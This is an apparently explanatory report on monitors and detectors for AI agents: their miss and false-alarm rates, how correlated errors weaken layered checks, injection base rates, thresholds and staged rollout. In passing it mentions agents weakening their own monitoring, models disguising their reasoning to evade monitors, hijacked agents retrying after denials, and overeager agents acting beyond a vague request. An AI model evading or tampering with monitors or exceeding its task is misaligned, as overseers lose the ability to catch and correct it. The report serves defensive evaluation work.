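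A small number of reports also leaves the miss rate uncertain. Even if employees reported a random sample of ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company considers this test easier than real use in several respects.

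When OpenAI published these results, one critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how the monitor would perform against an agent trying to evade it. A researcher who worked on the monitor replied that the agent would first have to think of a way to evade it, and that the monitor would probably detect this planning because current models seem unable to control what they write in their reasoning. This answer is reasonable for now, but it gives no miss rate and assumes that future models' reasoning will be just as revealing. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks, including models trained to disguise their reasoning, was a high priority.

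Another critic objected to using OpenAI's latest model to monitor itself, because a scheming model might not report its own behaviour. The researcher agreed that this was a concern, but thought the most capable models were currently the best choice for the main monitor. Several monitors, including older models, check each session, and most of the misbehaviour they find comes from agents being too intent on completing the task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so operators also need to prevent agents from tampering with their monitors.

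## Do detectors catch more when they are combined?

OpenAI runs several monitors on each session in case one of them misses something. A second detector helps to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 20% still get through.

### The arithmetic of joint errors

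Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two detectors each miss 20% of cases, the probability that both miss the same case is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A moderate correlation of 0.4 raises this joint miss rate to 10.4%, from 4% when the misses are uncorrelated.

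The formula applies when a flag from either detector is enough to block. In that arrangement, false alarms add up. The system can instead let the second detector review only what the first one flagged, and block only if both agree. This removes false alarms, but an attack now succeeds if either detector misses it. The table compares the two arrangements for detectors that each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases:

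| | Missed, independent errors | Missed, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Either flag blocks | 4% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Both must flag | 36% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |

Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses.

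### How much do real errors overlap?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between checkers on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a checker should block. One checker was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language-model judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
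|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent detectors:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges come to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 detectors, and the rules with a judge come to about 2.1. Choosing a judge from a different company barely helped, since those pairs came to 1.3 to 1.4. Some actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang estimates that this shared difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how it is measured.

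Programs written independently by different people can also share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In a later study of AI-written programs, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected if their errors were independent.

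A detector's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed.

The 1.3% for rules and a judge is probably optimistic. The rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test actions and patched them after seeing others. The rules missed 52.9% of the remaining actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, the errors of rules and judges were only about halfway between identical and independent. Nobody was trying to evade the checkers either, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can avoid them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

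### Giving detectors different things to read

Even detectors that read the same text can complement each other. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) examines the errors of several injection detectors case by case. The detectors tend to miss the same well-hidden attacks, but some also miss attacks in long structured text, while another's errors are mostly false alarms.

Detectors are more likely to make different errors if they read different material at different points in the agent loop. In the calendar example, rewording the planted sentence may fool the injection detector, but the other two detectors check the outgoing email, which still sends the attendee list to an unknown address. Anthropic relies on this difference in auto mode, where the action classifier never reads the text that may have hijacked the agent. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past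 one, but it hasn't published how often attacks get past both.

A vague request can still weaken several defences at once. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to work out what to do from the content it read. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the event description requires, the injection detector and the action check have little to compare the planted sentence with.

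Some detectors can't catch certain kinds of failure. If each of the three detectors independently misses 20% of planted instructions, all three miss only 0.8%. But only the personal-data detector and the action check can catch an overeager assistant that sends the attendee list to a caterer. If each independently misses 20% of these cases, both miss 4%. Both can also raise a false alarm on a legitimate email to reception.

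### LlamaFirewall's combined results

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe Meta's combination of detectors as a final layer of defence. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text, and AlignmentCheck, which they called experimental, judges the agent's reasoning and actions. Meta tested them on AgentDojo with agents built on ten language models. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results for each part:

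| | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No detector | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Prompt Guard 2 alone had little effect on task completion. With both detectors, the agents completed 42.7% of tasks, which The Daily Pac calls a modest drop.

These figures suggest that the two detectors make fairly different errors. Prompt Guard 2 let through about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (7.5 / 17.6), and AlignmentCheck let through about 16%. If their errors were independent, about 7% would get past both, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. If Prompt Guard 2 caught nothing that AlignmentCheck missed, the rate would stay at AlignmentCheck's 2.9%. The measured rate of 1.75% is closer to what independent errors would give. This is a rough estimate, because an agent may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

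The attacks were also fixed in advance, and detectors can do worse against attackers who adapt. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

### When the whole differs from its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven chatbot safeguards against an attacker who adapted to each one. Based on separate tests of six of them, 47% of attacks should have got past all six combined, but 57% did when the researchers attacked the combined system. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining all six still helped, but none of the four pairs they tested blocked more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

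False refusals rose even more. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the others no longer read the same text as in their separate tests. The experiment used an older chatbot model and no agents, so its percentages may not apply to newer models or to agents. But adding a warning or masking an address also changes what an agent reads, so operators need to test the whole combination.

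Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found a harmful interaction between defenses in a coding agent. A sandbox with no network access prevented all harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one test and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required it to upload a report. They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent any request a guard approved. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the report, because the guard checked only the destination. The study is small and used one model.

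### The cost of each response

If the system stops a task whenever a detector flags something, the user's task goes unfinished even when the flag is correct. *AgentVisor* (2026) reports that an agent that rejected flagged input completed none of its tasks under direct injection and 13.3% under indirect injection. When the system instead removed the injected part and continued, the agent completed 85.6% under direct injection and 66.7% under indirect injection.

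Cleaning tool outputs can help an agent complete more tasks under attack, but adding another filter can cancel that gain. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, under attack on AgentDojo, completed 60.9% of tasks without a defence, 32.0% with an injection detector and 68.0% with a sanitizer that cleans tool outputs. Combining the sanitizer with another filter reduced completion to 60.5%, slightly below the rate without a defence.

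A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken block, but a warning protects the user only if the agent acts on it. Anthropic uses a warning where discarding the output would waste a lot of work. If a second agent has finished its part of a task and the classifier finds a problem in that agent's history, Claude Code keeps the results and adds a warning.

Letting an agent try another route after a blocked action makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts. Auto mode stops after three denials in a row. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar actions alike. The chance would keep rising if there were no limit on attempts.

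Human approval has the same weakness. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a hijacked agent that kept asking for permission from a reviewer who grew tired. With no other check in place, the agent eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Automatically denying further requests after a fixed number restored a limit on the harm.

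Operators also have to decide whether a request for human review counts as catching an attack. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every such request counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. The lower figure is appropriate only if a reviewer is available and rejects the action.

### Defences that don't need to recognise an attack

Developers can also withhold the permissions an attacker would need, keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan, or train a model to ignore planted instructions.

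Training has helped considerably. Ma and colleagues report that, without any added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o mini, 6.9% against GPT-5.4 mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But a trained model can still fail, and the published results depend on the tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, completed about 80% of AgentDojo tasks under attack but 53.4% of the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026).

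CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Tool outputs can supply values to this program but cannot add steps, and labels on the values restrict where they can go. In the design review example, the program would find the meeting, change its date and report back. The planted sentence could not add a step that sends an email, however it was worded.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models. This reduction depends on how strictly CaMeL enforces its rules. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' test, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it succeeded in only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) on the banking tasks with policy checks on. Some of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on what it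 finds, which strict rules prevent.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can be simpler. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an email assistant split into two agents, so that the one that reads untrusted messages has no tool for sending messages. Of 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent, two still succeeded. Singh and Srinivasa note that Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

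The main argument for relying on permissions is that they still work when the model has been fooled. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two open models behind a monitor that allowed only the actions needed for the task. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. Permissions tied to the task would have admitted one of 33 attack variants, while a simple list of allowed tools would have admitted 27.

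Detection sometimes did better than the monitor in these tests. On the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced attack success to 0%, compared with 7.7% for the monitor. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the detector is not guaranteed to stop an attacker who adapts.

### Harm within granted permissions

Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires. An agent allowed to write a report can write a false one, and an agent allowed to send an email can include a malicious link. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 14 of the cases it analyzed (78%) to attacks that used the same type of action as the legitimate task. Its permission system also reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

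Detectors can cover some of this gap. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding a detector and marking of untrusted text behind the task-bound monitor reduced the success of single attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. These additions also prevented 4.5% of harmless completions, and a fully compromised model still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes.

Overeager actions are harder to prevent through design because the agent may need the permission it misuses. The assistant that rearranged half the department's Friday meetings used only its calendar access. CaMeL would keep a stranger from changing the plan, but the model could still write an overeager plan from a vague request. Letting the assistant change only the design review would have prevented the other changes, but it would also have stopped the assistant from moving a conflicting meeting when the user wanted it to.

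## How many false alarms do small error rates produce at scale?

Suppose a company's agents read one million tool outputs in a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain an injection. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 800 of these. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless outputs, producing 9,990 false alarms. The detector's precision is therefore 800 / 10,790, or about 7%.

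The next table keeps the traffic the same and changes the two rates:

| Detection rate | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

Catching every injection hardly improves precision, whereas a tenfold cut in the FPR raises it from 7% to 44%.

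The absence of a flag is much more reliable than a flag. In the first row, only 200 of the 989,210 unflagged outputs (about one in 5,000) contain an injection, but those 200 still reach the agent.

### The formula and its history

If a share π of N outputs is injected, the detector makes π × N × TPR correct flags and (1 − π) × N × FPR false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

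precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Doubling the traffic doubles the number of false alarms but doesn't change precision, which depends only on the two error rates and the base rate π. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, and the common mistake of ignoring π is called the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyzes software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection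 rate does, and he doubted that they could reach 1 in 100,000. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

Tests of agent detectors often hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% on a test set that was half attacks.

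This detector's precision also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt with an open Llama model. This combination had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision would be 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. Meta's own product adds Prompt Guard 2 and uses a different model by default, so its precision may differ.

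Detectors of failed tasks have the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif report precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% had failed. They calculate that, at a 10% false-positive rate, their combined detector's precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

### How common are injections on the web?

The 0.1% in the example is invented, and little public data exists to replace it. The best measurements come from web pages, which are easy to collect.

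Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as real injections, on 9,676 pages. The other 57% of matches were harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

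This comes to about eight pages per million. At that base rate, the detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,550 false alarms for every correct flag.

An operator shouldn't use eight in a million as the base rate for an agent, for several reasons:

- The search could find only known phrases, so it probably missed many injections.
- The confirmed pages belonged to just 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Most agents may never visit one, while an agent that works with an affected site could meet injections constantly.
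- Some of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots, and operators may disagree about whether those are attacks.
- An attacker can send an email or a calendar invitation to a chosen victim, and a survey of web pages doesn't measure that.

Successful attacks are rarer still. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models process pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. That maximum was for smaller models reading plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

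Google ran a similar search and described it on its security blog in April 2026. Most of the initial matches were again harmless text about injections, such as research papers and security articles, so Google had Gemini classify the matches before people checked them. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but a relative increase doesn't give a base rate.

### Why a rate of detections is not a rate of attacks

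Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reports a much higher figure from live traffic in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. Check Point Research takes the rise as a sign that indirect injections are becoming a practical threat, because they tend to arrive inside long documents and web pages.

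But the 1% is a share of prompts that a detector flagged. If d is the share of all prompts flagged, then

d = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (d − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector flags 0.9% of prompts and catches 80% of attacks. If it never raises a false alarm, attacks make up 1.1% of prompts. If its FPR is 0.5%, attacks make up 0.5%. If its FPR is 0.9%, there may be no attacks. So readers need the detector's error rates on the same traffic to work out an attack rate from the reported figure.

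The fivefold increase is a little more informative. If the error rates stayed constant, attacks must have increased at least fivefold, because false alarms would produce the same number of flags per prompt in both months. However, Check Point Research also says that prompts were growing to include more web pages, documents and tool outputs, which could have raised the FPR because longer texts give a detector more chances to make a mistake. The increase is decent evidence of a change in the attacks, the harmless traffic or both.

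Personal data is probably a more common problem than injection. Check Point Research classed about 4% of prompts to generative AI tools as high-risk for exposing sensitive data, up from 2% a year earlier. If 4% were the true base rate, a detector that caught 80% of cases with a 1% FPR would have a precision of 77%, compared with 7% for injections in the example. But the 4% figure has the same weakness, and a risky prompt isn't necessarily a leak.

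### How false alarms add up over a task

A detector may check an agent dozens of times during one task. If each check has a chance p of wrongly flagging a harmless step, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk in this way, as the chance of any alarm during a whole harmless sequence.

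 A detector with a 5% FPR per check has a false-alarm risk of 40% over ten checks:

| FPR per check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

This accumulation is how a detector in Liu's study could flag 30.1% of harmless outputs and stop 69.1% of tasks.

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because the steps of a task share the same user, tools and conversation. At a 5% FPR, 5% of ten-step tasks have a false alarm if the detector wrongly flags every step in the affected tasks, and 50% do if it never wrongly flags more than one step per task.

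Raghav (2026) measured false alarms in a simulated workplace in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another agent pressed it to share the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, an activation probe estimated whether that agent was about to share the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in separate episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

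In the test episodes with the Qwen3-32B model, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, but only 24% of its flags were correct. In the episodes where the agent never gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls, close to the intended 5%. These episodes had a median of 23 calls, so independent errors at a 5% rate would cause at least one false alarm in about 69% of them. The probe raised at least one in 30 of the 51 (59%).

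Raghav attributes this to clustering. The probe raised 77 flags in those 30 episodes, so an episode with one false alarm usually had more. The rate also varied between scenarios, from 1.9% of harmless calls when the secret was a reserve price to 14.3% when it was an integration code. With only 51 episodes, the 95% interval around 59% runs from about 45% to 71%, so the difference from 69% could be partly chance. Clustering didn't help much, since an operator who stopped the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most of the harmless episodes.

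The probe might raise more false alarms in a real office because it responds more to an upcoming disclosure than to a broken rule. In further tests, it flagged nearly every permitted disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret.

### A high AUROC with no detections

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used activation probes to predict whether an AgentDojo agent that had just read an injected tool output would go on to obey the attacker. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted an alarm on any run as an alarm for the case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

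These two results are compatible because a strict threshold depends only on the few harmless runs with the highest scores. Suppose 8% of harmless runs score above every harmful run, and the other 92% score below every harmful run. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless runs catches no harmful ones.

In Gao's test, the threshold was also too strict for the new cases, since it flagged no harmless ones either. Two other probes had thresholds that were too loose, producing false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases instead of the intended 10%.

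The result comes from one small model and one type of attack, and the test had only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. It therefore doesn't show that probes are useless. On two other datasets, probes combined with text-based signals had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

### Why a 5% limit needs at least 59 harmless cases

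An operator usually chooses a threshold from a sample of harmless cases, and a small sample is not enough to enforce a strict limit on false alarms. The most cautious choice is to flag only cases that score higher than every case in the sample.

1. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the 5% limit only if it is below t.
2. That happens only if every case in the sample scored below t.
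3. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so. For m independent cases, the chance is 0.95ᵐ.
4. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05.
5. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases.

The same calculation gives minimum sample sizes of 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. An operator who wants a lower threshold, so that the detector catches more, needs a larger sample to certify the same limit.

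The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case, because whatever triggers the detector in one attempt will probably trigger it in the others. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and so set no threshold. Without a threshold, the detector could never raise an alarm, so reporting zero false alarms would have been misleading.

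A guarantee based on a sample, however large, does not extend to traffic of a different kind. The probe that raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases had a threshold certified on a sample of 100 to keep the rate below 10%. If the sample and the test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring. The test cases were evidently different, although both sets came from AgentDojo. Live traffic could differ from an operator's sample by much more.

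### Reviewers and alert fatigue

If a person needs two minutes to review a flag, the 10,790 flags in the opening example take 360 hours, a day's work for 45 people. At a 0.1% FPR, there are 1,799 flags, which seven or eight people could review in a day.

Most companies would hire too few reviewers to read every flag. Suppose the team can review 1,000 flags a day, picked at random. At a precision of about 7%, it finds about 74 of the day's 1,000 injections, although the detector flagged 800. If a stricter threshold lowers the detection rate to 60% and the FPR to 0.1%, the detector flags 600 injections and 999 harmless outputs. The same team then finds about 375 injections, five times as many as before, even though the detector flags fewer of them. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first has a similar effect.

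The calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive, which they may not. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the teams that watch company networks for attacks. In one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Analysts who face constant false alarms start to suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, or rely on the tool's severity score. These habits save time but create blind spots that attackers can use.

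Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore them all, even when there were few alarms and there was time to investigate each one. He also mentions old advice that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. Users who approve an agent's permission prompts by habit may be showing the same effect.

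### Choosing a threshold from costs

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when attackers are rare, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. A practical way to choose between two thresholds is to compare their costs.

In the example, the lenient threshold (80% detection, 1% FPR) catches 200 more injections a day than the strict one (60% detection, 0.1% FPR) but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 45 for each extra injection caught. The lenient threshold is worth using if stopping an injection is worth more than avoiding 45 false alarms. Each extra injection caught costs about $90 if a false alarm takes $2 of a reviewer's time, or about $900 if a false alarm ends a task worth $20.

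In general, lowering the threshold pays as long as

π × (gain in TPR) × (benefit of a catch) > (1 − π) × (rise in FPR) × (cost of a false alarm)

The formula is hard to apply because the base rate and the benefit of catching an injection are both uncertain. Many injections are pranks that the agent would have ignored, but a few could be disastrous. Gao gives a similar formula but did not measure the costs. Naagarajan and Streif suggest setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. This avoids estimating the harm from an attack, but it doesn't establish whether the team is large enough.

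An operator can also use a lenient threshold for sending a single call to review and a strict one for halting the agent, as Raghav proposes. The strict threshold should limit the share of harmless episodes with any alarm, because a single alarm ends the episode. However, when Raghav raised the threshold until only 2 of the 51 harmless episodes had a false alarm, the number of leaking episodes the probe caught in time fell from 33 to 10, out of 38.

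Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold on the test episodes to show the tradeoff. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes, also meant to raise false alarms in about 5% of harmless episodes, raised them in 29%.

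## How are detectors tested before wide rollout?

A detector that does well on one kind of traffic can do badly on another, so careful operators test it in stages. They start with recorded examples, where mistakes can't hurt anyone, and later involve real users.

| Stage | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Both error rates on familiar kinds of data | New tools, formats and attacks |
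| Replay of the operator's own harmless traffic | False alarms on what the agent really reads | Missed attacks |
| Red-teaming with unseen attacks | Misses on unfamiliar attacks | How common such attacks are |
| Shadow mode | False alarms and workload on live traffic | What happens after a block |
| Limited release | How agents and users react to blocks | Rare, serious failures |
| Checks after launch | Changes over time | Misses that nobody notices |

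### Before the detector reads live traffic

Developers can test a detector on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. This quickly measures the false-positive and false-negative rates, but randomly selected examples may resemble the training data too closely, as Fomin's experiments with activation probes showed. Holding out whole sources, such as everything from one tool, makes the test stricter.

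Replaying ordinary tasks can reveal false alarms that public test sets miss. The office assistant's operator could repeat routine calendar searches and room bookings in an environment without attacks, as Liu did with AgentDojo, and count the flags. To certify that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the operator would need at least 299 independent harmless cases.

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The developers shouldn't see all of the red team's attacks in advance. Otherwise they can adjust the detector until it catches those particular attacks, and the test no longer measures how well it catches others.

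### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

The number of attacks in a red-team test can be misleading. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks. They retrained each model on the successful attacks from one tool, then tested it with three kinds of attack it had not encountered. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three hijacked:

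| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, but training on them gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. The Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those results barely test whether a larger collection helps. The Qwen collections differed a lot in size (7,132 and 4,282), and the larger one gave a weaker defence under one training method and a slightly stronger one under the other. The 40 tasks were also known weak spots, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). The results therefore suggest that a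 larger collection doesn't reliably improve the defence, but they don't show that it generally weakens it.

A separate measurement gives better evidence of repetition. A language model described how each successful attack overrode the user's request, and software condensed the descriptions into a short list of strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained a set of attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, however many attacks the tool added. PISmith's score soon stagnated or fell. A third tool, which He and colleagues rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The reward used the same kind of score, which may have favoured this tool.

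He and colleagues retrained agents rather than detectors, but a detector test can have the same flaw. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 attacks. It catches 900 that are rewordings of one strategy and misses the other 100, which use nine other strategies. Its detection rate is 90%, but it catches only one of the ten strategies. A red team should therefore report results by strategy as well as in total.

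### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a detector runs on live traffic and records its flags without acting on them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers this as "detect mode" in Bedrock Guardrails, its set of filters for AI applications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) presents the mode as a way to evaluate filters before deploying them. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the response comes with a trace, a record of what the filter found.

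AWS also has a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves any decision to block to the developer, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Storing scores rather than only flags lets the operator later try different thresholds on the same traffic.

Shadow mode measures false alarms well. In the earlier example of one million tool outputs a day, the detector flags 10,790, or 1.08%. Almost all the outputs are harmless, so the operator can tell before anyone reviews a flag that the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 1.08%. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen flags would then show that precision is about 7%, give or take 2.6 percentage points.

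Missed attacks are much harder to measure this way. In the same example, a person who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs would have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 200 missed injections.

Operators can instead test the detector on harmful cases that people have found by other means. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor designed to detect models cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. Examples found by hand tend to be more noticeable, so the real miss rate may be higher than estimated.

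Shadow mode can't show what an agent does after a block. If the detector flags the assistant's email to the outside address, the assistant still sends it, and the log records what happened after that. If the email had been blocked, the agent might have given up, asked the user or tried another route. A system that handles sensitive data also needs another safeguard while the detector is only recording.

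### Limited release

In a limited release, operators turn on blocking for a small share of users or tasks. They can then measure how often agents recover from a block, how many tasks fail, how long checks take and how many users switch the detector off.

The operator should also test what happens when the detector fails. For example, MuleSoft's software for connecting business applications can call Bedrock Guardrails. By default, it rejects a request if the guardrail call fails or takes longer than five seconds. The operator can choose to let requests through unchecked, which keeps the service running during an outage but removes the protection. Disconnecting the detector during a limited release shows whether the setting works as intended.

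Randomly assigning users to sessions with or without the detector would show whether it reduces harm, but serious harm may be too rare for a small trial to measure the effect. Suppose it occurs in one session in 10,000, and the detector halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 470,000 sessions in each group. A large provider may have that many sessions, but most operators testing an agent for their own staff won't.

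### How auto mode reached its users

Auto mode, the action classifier in Claude Code, went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) covers the first two steps, and later announcements cover the rest:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Optional preview for Team plan users, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days |
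| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
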